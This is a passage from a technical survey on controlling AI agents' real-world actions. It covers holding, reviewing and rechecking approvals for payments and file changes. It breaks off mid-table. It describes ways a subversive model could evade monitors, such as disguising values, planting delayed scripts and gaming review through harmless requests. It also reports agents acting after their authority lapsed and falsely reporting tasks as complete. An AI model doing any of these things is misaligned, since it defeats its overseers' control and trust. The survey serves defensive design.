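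Real agents also react to being blocked. Ray ran 389 pairs of tests, each comparing an agent without a gate to the same agent behind a gate that used a 7-billion-parameter model as its judge. A planted instruction succeeded only without the gate in 29 pairs, and only with the gate in 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but they show that an operator cannot predict a gate's effect just by applying it to recordings of an agent that worked without one.

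A stricter gate did better. 34 attacks succeeded only without it, and five succeeded only with it. But in a larger set of 949 runs, this gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

### The output commit rule

Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long had to let programs do work that may later be undone, in their case because of a crash rather than a rejected action. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, describe systems that regularly save their state and return to a saved state after a failure. Returning to a saved state does not undo effects on the outside world, which is the difficulty with what Gray called real actions.

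Suppose a cash machine's computer reduces a customer's balance in memory, dispenses $100 and then crashes. If it last saved its state before the withdrawal, the customer has the money and the bank has no record of it. Before dispensing anything, the computer should therefore save enough information to recover the new balance. More generally, before a system sends any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

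Following the rule delays output, and saving the state slows the system down. Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006), in *Rethink the Sync*, greatly reduced the time lost on ordinary computers. When a program saves a file, the operating system usually either makes the program wait until the data is on the disk, which is slow, or lets it continue immediately, in which case the screen may display "saved" just before a power cut destroys the data.

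Their system lets the program continue but holds back its output:

1. The program changes a file, and the operating system lets it carry on before the change reaches the disk.
2. The operating system marks the program as dependent on that change.
3. If the program sends something to the screen or the network, the operating system puts it in a buffer.
4. If another program on the same computer reads data from the first, the operating system marks that program too.
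5. When the change reaches the disk, the operating system releases the output that depended on it.

The program must wait if it does something whose consequences the operating system cannot track. Even in tests that used the disk heavily, the system ran within 7% of the speed of the ordinary file system that does not wait for the disk. It was up to 100 times faster than a version that waited for every change to be safely written to disk.

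An admission layer can use the same method, waiting for the reviewer's decision instead of the disk write. The email telling the supplier that the money is on its way depends on the held payment, so the layer holds the email too. But a disk write takes a fraction of a second and nearly always succeeds, whereas a reviewer may take an hour and then refuse. The agent can therefore do much more work while it waits, and will more often have to abandon that work.

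Several recent systems apply this method to agents to save time. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that starts later tool calls before earlier ones have finished, runs them on private copies, and commits the results in their original order after checking them. Agents finished software tasks 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, and the system never accepted a wrong result in 4,010 checked records. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that lets agents continue from provisional results, but they may not act early when a sandbox cannot isolate the effects.

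*SPECMEM* (2026) measures the effect of that restriction in simulated streams of 400 tool calls. Its system drafts calls in advance and checks afterwards whether they were right. Executing drafts without waiting for the check caused 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Holding back all calls to irreversible tools until after the check necessarily reduced this to zero. It delayed about 41 correct calls per stream, while about 214 harmless ones still ran early. As with Atomix, the result depends on the tools being labelled correctly.

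These systems protect against wrong guesses about what an agent will do next. Once the agent has confirmed a payment, they let the payment go ahead.

### How Kairos holds effects

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos to hold effects until someone has judged whether they should happen. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and Kairos is a layer at that machine's boundary. The agent can reach the outside only through its working folder, the network and the terminal that connects it to the user. A payment request looks the same at this boundary whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

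Hempel and colleagues separate keeping effects inside the boundary, which they call confinement, from deciding which ones to let out. Confinement consists of three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

The guarantees hold however the agent behaves and however the monitor makes its decisions. They depend on the working folder, network and terminal being the only ways out, and on the monitor and the computer it runs on working correctly.

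The monitor can release, refuse or hold each effect. Hempel and colleagues call holding an effect "deferring" it. The monitor chooses by applying a written policy, without using a language model. If a rule forbids the effect, for example because it would delete a project's history, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a source the operator trusts, and whether any sensitive data in the effect is allowed to go to the effect's destination. It releases the effect if both checks pass and defers it otherwise.

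If the user typed a payment's account number into the task, the number comes from a trusted source and the monitor can release the payment. If the agent found the number in an email, the monitor defers the payment, and a reviewer decides whether to release it by looking at the task, the held effects and what the agent has done so far. The reviewer can release only what the policy deferred and cannot overturn a refusal.

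What happens while the monitor holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in return:

| Type of effect | Example | What happens while the decision is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Changing a file | Kairos makes the change on a private copy, which the agent can use |
| Stalled | A request that only reports success | Kairos keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Blocking | Fetching a web page | The agent waits, because it needs the actual page |

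Kairos assigns network requests to these types by their form. It assumes that the agent needs the reply when a request fetches something, but not when it changes something on another system. This assumption will sometimes be wrong. For example, a payment service may return a transaction number that the agent has to enter in the accounts, and a stand-in reply cannot supply it.

Hempel and colleagues give a programming example in which waiting makes the decision much easier. A setup guide includes a step for the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code (records a new version). Legitimate guides include such steps too, so a monitor that had to decide immediately would either break ordinary setups or risk letting in something harmful. Kairos makes the change on the private copy and lets the agent keep working. When the agent commits code, the script runs and tries to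 send a secret key to an outsider. The policy blocks this, and the reviewer now has a good reason to discard the script.

However, the evidence has to appear during the hold. A script written to wait a week before doing harm would look just like a legitimate one. This is a serious limitation if the model is subversive.

### Settling the held work

Once Kairos defers an effect, it holds the effects that follow in the same group, because they may depend on the first. It must settle the group before any content based on a stand-in reply can leave the machine. If the agent receives a stand-in reply to a payment and then tries to email the supplier about it, the reviewer must decide on the payment before the email can go. This is the output commit rule with a reviewer's decision instead of a saved state. Kairos also settles the group when the task ends.

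If the reviewer approves, Kairos applies the file changes to the real folder and sends the held requests. If the reviewer refuses, Kairos discards both, and no one outside can tell that the agent proposed them.

The agent's context, the text the model works from, may still include a payment that never happened. Kairos cannot erase this because it works with agents whose software it cannot alter. It sends the agent a notice that lists the withheld effects and tells it to continue with the rest of the task. Bauer and colleagues likewise suggested in 2002 that a monitor should signal to the program that it has suppressed an action. Atomix, by contrast, tells the agent at the start that its request is in a queue. This seems safer for payments, since the agent then has less reason to treat the money as sent.

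The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. If a second effect needs holding, or a request would change something on another system, the reviewer has to decide on the first group before the agent can continue. The invoice agent could therefore read mail and edit its private copy of the spreadsheet during the hour-long wait for its first payment, but it would have to stop at the second. With a language model as the reviewer, as in Hempel and colleagues' tests, the stop would normally be short. An operator who relied on human reviewers would need a version that can hold several independent payments at once.

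### How well it worked

On AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, Kairos did well on both measures. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the reviewer:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
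| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing everything doubtful | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The small rise in ordinary tasks completed, from 82.7% to 85.1%, is probably noise, since each figure comes from a single run. The rise under attack may be because an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, whereas Kairos blocks the planted action and tells the agent to continue the task.

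The policy alone released 83% of effects in ordinary runs, and the reviewer refused only one of those it received. Although relatively few effects reached the reviewer, the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks when Hempel and colleagues refused everything the policy would have deferred.

This comparison does not show how much the agent gained by continuing to work, because the strict version removed both the holding and the reviewer. A third version, in which the agent stopped and waited for the reviewer each time, might have completed just as many tasks. The main argument for letting the agent continue is that the reviewer sees more evidence, but the benchmarks hardly test this. Hempel and colleagues point out that none of them includes an attack whose steps are each legitimate.

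The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so there was no real machine boundary to guard. Hempel and colleagues therefore connected Kairos's policy, holding and review to the simulated tools and measured the delay from the real boundary separately. The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, so an agent performing 10,000 file operations would take 19 seconds longer. The reviewing model increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

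When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent did about equally well, at 7.7%. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so someone who knew the system's design could probably succeed more often.

### The cost of repeated holds

Holding effects caused more trouble on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended. Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence (51.7% against 53.3%). But under attack it completed only 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% without the defence.

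Hempel and colleagues trace this loss to held effects that later steps needed. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Tasks with more holds may also be harder in other ways, so the holds may not account for the whole difference. Still, holds could cause such a loss. Suppose the invoice agent registers a new supplier, and the layer holds the registration and returns a stand-in reply. The agent needs the supplier's reference number to record the invoice, and it needs the recorded invoice to prepare the payment. After two or three such steps, much of its work depends on information it does not have.

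Kairos makes this worse by repeatedly holding effects that use the same information. If the reviewer releases an effect that uses an address from an email, the decision covers only that effect, so Kairos defers again the next time the agent uses the address. The reviewer also has to read a longer history each time.

Hempel and colleagues suggest grouping effects by the information they derive from. The reviewer could then look at a shorter history, and one release could cover later effects with the same origin and destination. This would reduce holds, but the reviewer would approve some effects before seeing them, as with Progent's approval of new rules. Kairos cannot yet do this because it compares text and cannot reliably determine whether two values have the same origin.

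An operator can avoid some of the trouble by reordering the work. The agent could register all new suppliers first and move on to other jobs while the reviewer decides, so that it has real reference numbers by the time it records the invoices. Holding an action works best when nothing else in the task depends on its result, which is often true of a payment at the end.

### What the guarantees cover if the agent is hostile

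Hempel and colleagues claim the three confinement guarantees even against a fully adversarial agent, which may attempt anything and try to mislead the monitor about its purpose. They list several things that the guarantees leave out:

- escape from the virtual machine
- hidden channels of the kind Lampson described
- attempts to make the system unavailable
- harm that the agent causes only through the text of its answer to the user.

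They also assume that the company supplying the model does not cooperate with the attacker, though an operator who runs the model inside the virtual machine does not need this assumption.

Hempel and colleagues do not claim that Kairos's monitor releases the right effects. Kairos checks whether a value comes from a trusted source by comparing it with text the agent has received from such sources, ignoring capitalization and spaces. This check works against an agent that follows planted instructions without disguising what it is doing. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that deliberately change values to hide their origin, which a subversive model might do.

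Under this policy, Kairos defers a legitimate payment if it does not recognise a trusted account number, which takes up some of the reviewer's time. But if it does not recognise sensitive data, it may release a message that should not have been sent. The policy therefore protects better against payments to unknown accounts than against leaks, and an operator who distrusts the model should not rely on the policy to catch disguised data.

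In the invoice agent's case, Kairos would hold a payment to an account number the model had invented, because no trusted source contains that number. It might release a payment to a registered supplier even if the firm owes it nothing, because the supplier's account number comes from a trusted source. The operator could have the policy defer every payment above a certain amount, wherever the account number came from. The second guarantee would then keep the money in the firm's account until the reviewer released the payment, even if the model was subversive.

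## Does an approval still apply when the action takes effect?

A reviewer approves a payment at one time, and the money leaves at another. In between, the amount, the recipient's account, the reviewer's authority or the state of the firm's books may change. Suppose the invoice agent's day goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent asks to pay $4,000 for invoice 118, and the admission layer holds the payment. |
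| 9:20 | A manager approves it, but the bank's payment service is down. |
| 14:00 | The service recovers. The layer sends the order, and the connection drops before the bank replies. |
| 14:05 | The agent asks to try again. |
| 14:30 | The manager cancels the payment. |

Even in this ordinary case, a layer that records only the word "approved" could pay the wrong account, pay twice, or pay after the cancellation.

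### What the layer must check at release

Between 9:20 and 14:00, the agent might change the account number in the waiting request. The payment would then differ from the one the manager approved, so the approval must specify the exact effect, including the amount, the account and the invoice. The layer should look up the account number before the manager sees the request, in case someone edits the supplier directory later. Before sending the payment, it should compare the full request with the approved version.

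An approval can also stop being valid even if the request stays the same. The manager may have withdrawn it or lost the authority to give it, or a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand during the outage. The layer has to check these facts again at release. An expiry time also helps because it limits how long they have to change.

The agent's second request, at 14:05, matches the approval exactly, so unless the approval works only once, the firm could pay another $4,000 each time the agent repeats the request. The cancellation at 14:30 must end the approval everywhere, including in any program that read it earlier and is still waiting to act on it.

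Real products have failed some of these checks. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) from three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, the programming tool Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, the agent program OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are.

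Agent frameworks can have the same gap. LangChain's approval feature carries out an approved call without checking whether anything has changed since the agent requested it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner of a record changed the relevant facts while LangChain was waiting for approval, and all 28 resulting writes went through without authority.

### How CommitGate checks authority

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is CommitGate, which requires one complete and current justification for each effect. A justification can have five parts. For the $4,000 payment, they might be:

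- *Grant*: the manager's approval of this exact payment is still in force.
- *Premises*: invoice 118 is unpaid and has not changed since the manager saw it.
- *Dependencies*: the warehouse has confirmed delivery.
- *Binding*: the request about to go out matches the approved one.
- *Eligibility*: nobody has cancelled the task that the payment belongs to.

The grant and the binding are required, and the operator decides which of the others each type of effect needs. The system responsible for each fact signs it, so the agent cannot forge the evidence.

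All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approves the payment and the supplier then corrects the invoice. The manager approves the corrected version but withdraws that approval because the goods are damaged. The first approval is still in force, but only for the old invoice. A simpler checker might look separately for an approval in force and for evidence that matches the current invoice. It would find both and release the payment, although no approval in force covers the current invoice. CommitGate blocks the payment because the two pieces of evidence come from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro constructed cases of this kind but found none among the advisories.

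Given an effect *c* and a list *C* of possible justifications, CommitGate works like this:

1. It takes the next justification in *C*. If a required part is missing, it notes this and moves on.
2. It looks up the current facts and checks every part of the justification against them and against *c*.
3. If everything passes, it hands *c* to the *sink*, the component that makes the effect permanent. The sink checks the authority again and makes the change in one indivisible step.
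4. If no justification passes, it refuses and reports whether evidence was missing or failed a check.

The second check matters because the manager could withdraw the approval just after the first. The sink can lock the relevant records while it works, so that a withdrawal takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the change is complete.

Santos-Grueiro states the resulting guarantee as a proposition about commit safety. Let S be the state just before a commit and S′ the state just after it. Then

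if commit(*c*, *C*) takes S to S′, some justification in *C* is valid for *c* in S.

An earlier approval is therefore never enough by itself. The proof is machine-checked, but the result follows almost directly from how the sink works. Meeting the proof's assumptions is harder. The operator's policy must list every fact that matters, the systems that supply evidence must not falsify it, and every protected effect must pass through the sink.

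In scripted tests on three small systems, an ordinary recheck of the resource shortly before the write let through nine of 12 unauthorised changes, including all three in which authority disappeared after the check. CommitGate with an indivisible final check let through none and allowed all 12 legitimate changes. A sink that performed the full check without CommitGate did equally well, so the protection comes from the indivisible step. CommitGate mainly provides a reusable way to select and check the evidence. On average, it added less than a millisecond to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

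CommitGate also works with Atomix, which leaves the application to decide whether an action is authorized. Of ten test publications, Atomix with resource checks alone released six whose approval had expired or been withdrawn. With CommitGate added, it released only the four valid ones.

### When the approval and the money are in different systems

The firm's approval records and the bank's ledger belong to different organisations, so no single lock covers both. In Santos-Grueiro's design for such cases, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a single-use permission for one exact effect. The receiving service uses up the reservation in the same step that makes the change.

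The reservation expires after a time τ. If each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the receiving service can use the reservation at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 10.002 seconds. If the manager cancels one second after the approval service issues the reservation, the payment can still go through during the next nine seconds.

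Shorter reservations narrow this gap but may expire before a busy service can use them. In a cloud test with 16 simultaneous requests to different records, 95.5% finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within a second.

The bank would have to support these reservations. If it doesn't, the layer can still check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step within its own records, just before it sends the order. After that, the firm depends on what the bank does.

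### Can the agent notice that its approval has lapsed?

An agent that detected the change could stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 1,350 runs, in which five models each performed 54 synthetic tasks under five conditions. The authority remained valid in one condition, while in the other four something undermined it, such as an expired approval or a changed target. The software showed the model whether the authority was still valid, and the model had to commit or abort without investigating.

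| Model | Committed despite a warning | Committed when everything was valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

Claude Fable 5 came closest to both heeding warnings and completing valid tasks, though its figures leave out runs that its provider refused to process. Qwen, a small model, ignored nearly every warning. GPT-5.6 Sol heeded almost all of them but also aborted every valid task, because it would not proceed without a fresh check, which the study did not allow. CommitGate did not intervene in these runs, so they measure only the models' judgement. Forcing the models to either proceed or abort was also artificial, since a real agent could usually ask someone.

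A second study, of 1,440 runs, gave agents ordinary tools for reading and changing records. When the authority changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 unprotected runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents received a notice, these numbers fell to one and zero. Telling a cooperative agent when an approval lapses therefore makes sense. But the authority may change after the agent's last chance to read a notice, and a subversive model can ignore the notice, so the admission layer still has to check that the approval applies when the action takes effect.

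### Permissions that work only once

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) also uses reservations. The system checks a proposed effect against the agent's current goal and reserves that exact effect. It then records the effect and uses up the reservation at the same point. Each reservation depends on the current versions of the policy and the relevant facts. If the firm lowers the manager's approval limit at noon, a reservation made at 9:20 becomes invalid and the agent needs new authorisation.

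If the agent repeats a request that has already succeeded, the system returns the stored receipt and doesn't send a second payment. If the agent reuses that request's identifier with a different amount, the system refuses the new request.

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases, each with a legitimate version and one in which the agent exceeded its authority. The system let all the legitimate versions finish and none of the unauthorised ones. A strong alternative that checked the agent's whole planned sequence of actions, but not whether its permissions were up to date, let 11 unauthorised versions finish, five of which relied on outdated permissions. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the checks work as designed but don't measure how often they would help in practice.

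*HGC* (Majid, 2026) considers an organisation that switches between agent providers. Under the Host Governance Contract, a *host* that the organisation controls keeps the approvals and records while the agent software changes. Each approved action gets one *dispatch right*, which lets the host send that action's request at most once. Just before sending the request, the host rechecks the approval and the approver's authority, then permanently marks the right as used.

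This sequence determines what happens if the host crashes. If it sends the $4,000 payment first and crashes before marking the right as used, the right will still look unused after the restart, and the host might pay again. If it marks the right first and then crashes, the payment may not go out and the supplier would have to wait, but the firm doesn't pay twice.

| | CommitGate's reservation | Zhu and Wang's reservation | HGC's dispatch right |
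|---|---|---|---|
| When it is used up | In the same step as the change | In the same step as the record of the effect | Before the host sends the request |
| If the authority changes first | It may work until it expires | It stops working | The host checks again just before sending |
| Evidence | Machine-checked proofs and tests on local and cloud services | Proofs and tests on constructed cases | Informal arguments, with no implementation yet |

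For a payment through an outside bank, HGC's order is the safest of the three, because the firm cannot update its own records and the bank's in one step. But a person will need to find out what happened to some payments.

### Why a lost reply does not justify a retry

When the connection drops at 14:00, the bank may never have received the order, may have paid but lost the reply, or may still have the order in a queue. The firm sees the same timeout in all three cases.

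Looking for the payment before trying again seems sensible, but Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this cannot rule out a duplicate. Let T be the longest the agent waits before retrying when it finds no payment, and let λ be the delay before a completed payment appears in the bank's records. If the order was lost, the agent must retry within T to finish the job. Now suppose the order is in a queue and will go through at a time δ after the timeout, where

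δ > T + λ.

Until the agent retries, every lookup gives the same result as if the order had been lost, so the agent retries in this case too, and the bank pays $8,000. With a wait of up to five minutes and a two-minute delay in the records, any order that stays in the queue for more than seven minutes leads to a double payment.

If the bank guarantees that every order goes through or fails within a certain time, the layer can wait that long, plus any delay in updating the records, and then check the records to see whether the order went through. Few services document such a limit. In Li's simulations with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour limit got the right result only 84% of the time, and tasks took 50 minutes on average.

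A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the layer sends with the order. The bank carries out at most one order per key and answers any repeat with the original result. The layer can then resend the order with the same key, and the bank still pays the $4,000 only once.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the stronger models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, since nothing alerted the agent to the problem. In a further test with four models, Li made every service accept keys. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still on their way and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

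Most of the remaining duplicates happened because the agent sent its first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry. The admission layer should therefore assign the key itself and keep it the same for every retry. It also should not rely on agents to report duplicates, because they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that keys also have limits: a service may store a key only for a certain time, after which a retry is no longer safe. The best methods could confirm that the task had finished safely in only 28 of the paper's 37 simulated cases. Some tasks had already gone wrong at the start, and in others the available evidence was not enough to determine what had happened.

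The ambiguity is easier to resolve if the service and the record of the key share a database. The design in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) records each effect's identifier in the same transaction as the effect, so after a lost reply the client can look up that identifier or retry with it. A timeout alone never frees the reservation for other use.

### Holding related actions

An agent that cannot repeat a payment may propose the same payment as a new request. Keys and dispatch rights do not prevent this, because the new request has its own identifier. So while an action's outcome is unknown, HGC also holds other actions that could duplicate it or depend on it.

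In Majid's example, a firm changes agent provider after losing the reply to a purchase order. The new agent proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The host holds the proposal, finds the original order in the purchasing system, and discards the duplicate.

By default, this hold covers every controlled action in the agent's current run, so one lost reply at 14:00 could stop all of the invoice agent's payments for the afternoon. The operator can limit the hold to payments for the same invoice or supplier, but the host must use reliable records to identify those payments. Otherwise, a subversive model could describe the second $4,000 payment as being for a different debt.

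HGC is stricter than Li's remedy because the host never sends a request twice under one dispatch right, even if the bank accepts idempotency keys. The host must instead find evidence of the first request's outcome or obtain approval for a new action. This caution is inconvenient when the bank handles keys reliably, but it avoids relying on the bank to do so.

### What a cancellation can still stop

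If the manager had cancelled at noon, the layer could have discarded the payment. By 14:30, the order has gone out and nobody at the firm knows whether the bank has paid. The cancellation can stop further attempts, but it may be too late for the first order. If the bank has already paid, the firm has to request a refund, and that request may time out as well.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments, but it does not prevent a retry from carrying out a cancelled order. Suppose the bank never received the 14:00 order, the manager cancelled it at 14:30, and the layer sends it again at 14:40 under the same key. The bank would process the order as new and make the payment. The layer must therefore repeat all its release checks before every new attempt, even one that cannot cause a duplicate.

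It also matters when the receiving service checks authority. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. If the bank checks only on acceptance, a queued order can go through after the firm has withdrawn authority for it.

Cancelling the agent's run is not a reliable substitute for withdrawing the approval. *Stop Means Stop* found that, in all six frameworks it examined, a tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In two of them, resuming a run after an approval also repeated an action the agent had already taken. Under the proposed fix, the outside gate drops any effects it is still holding when a run is cancelled, and detects repeated actions.

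The common protocols for connecting agents guarantee little more. According to *Airlock* (2026), which is unrelated to the gate of the same name described earlier, the recipient of a cancellation under the Model Context Protocol "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, the recipient tries to cancel the work but may not succeed.

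### Crashes and missing answers

The layer can enforce single use only if it keeps a record of what it has already released. It must save each approval, cancellation and used permission to durable storage before acting on it, and after a restart it must restore any holds before it releases anything. If the firm restored the layer's records from a noon backup, the approval for the $4,000 payment would look unused, although the order went out at 14:00. Majid's guarantees explicitly assume that nobody can roll the records back like this. Santos-Grueiro's proofs don't cover crash recovery, so an operator who adopted CommitGate would have to establish separately that it recovers correctly.

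If the layer cannot complete its checks, perhaps because the approval service is down or a required fact is missing, it must refuse the effect or keep holding it. In Zhu and Wang's system, a check can end with "allow", "deny", "indeterminate" or "reauthorize", and only "allow" lets the effect proceed. By contrast, CrewAI, a widely used agent framework, lets a tool call go ahead if the check before it fails with certain kinds of error, according to *Airlock*'s comparison of frameworks. An agent that could trigger such an error could bypass the check.

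Refusing by default means that an outage in the approval service stops every payment that needs approval. A late payment is usually tolerable, but for an urgent protective action, such as blocking a stolen company card, the operator should arrange a second way to get a decision.

### A deciding authority outside the executing system

None of these checks helps if the agent can approve its own payment. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) proposes that the authority to approve an action should always lie outside the system that carries it out. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one independent researcher submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is dated 16 May 2026, is not a standard, and was due to expire on 17 November.

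B. sets six requirements:

1. No action begins without a decision to allow it.
2. The decision comes from outside the executing system's *trust domain*, roughly the set of components under the same control.
3. A refusal, a timeout, missing evidence or an unavailable authority blocks the action.
4. The executing system cannot approve its own actions or bypass, overwrite or forge the approval.
5. The decision exists before the action and applies to that specific action.
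6. An outsider can tell approved actions from unapproved ones.

B. calls a control that the executing system can get around a "surrogate boundary", however good its records are. If every payment must carry a manager's signed approval, but the signing key is on a server where the agent has a shell, the agent can sign its own approvals. A signature is then no evidence that the manager agreed. The agent can also get around the control if it can send payments without a signature.

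The draft is useful mainly as a checklist. It includes no implementation or tests, and it does not define exactly where one trust domain ends and another begins. For example, running an approval service on a separate server from the agent offers little separation if the agent can read an administrator password that opens both machines.

The six requirements also leave out most of what can go wrong after an approval, since they do not mention expiry, single use or cancellation. An approval that the manager gave at 9:20 and withdrew at noon would still exist before the payment and match it exactly. The operator would have to add the release checks to B.'s requirements and still choose who or what should make the decision.

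## Who should decide on a held action?

An admission layer can hold a payment until someone decides on it, and can check that the decision still applies when the money leaves, but the firm still loses the money if the decision is wrong.

The operator can give the decision to a person, to fixed rules or to another model. A person may know things that aren't in any record, and can answer for the result. Fixed rules always give the same decision on the same facts, and engineers can prove what the rules will do. A model can read a long task history in seconds and judge whether an action fits what the user wanted.

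### What a person adds

If the invoice agent asks to pay $4,800 to a supplier whose account number changed last week, the manager may remember that the supplier merged with another company in the spring, or that its bookkeeper always phones before changing anything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt to unexpected events among what people contribute as overseers.

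People also consider whether an action fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. An agent may have permission to delete a folder that the user never meant it to touch, and the user, having given the instructions, is well placed to notice.

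If the manager approves a fraudulent payment, the firm can ask for an explanation and withdraw the manager's authority to approve. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to check carefully. If the reviewer lacks the time or information to check, though, the firm has someone to blame but no real protection.

### How well people review agents' work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

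Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified the bad decisions. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference.

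A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That is a large difference, although both groups were small.

People show a similar weakness in everyday decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Still, 12 of 34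 let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

What the reviewer sees matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

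In a trial reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, its coding agent, users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though plans probably also contain more to disagree with.

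### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less to a message each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Part of the process is visible in brain imaging, which shows that nerve cells respond less to a repeated sight or sound, according to *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. In one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures.

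Something similar may happen to reviewers of agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by agents in public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not measure the code's quality.

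Software should not treat a run of approvals as standing permission. Salerno and colleagues point out that the run may reflect the reviewer's fatigue rather than a preference. A subversive model could otherwise request 50 harmless payments and gain the right to make the 51st without review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong:

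| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
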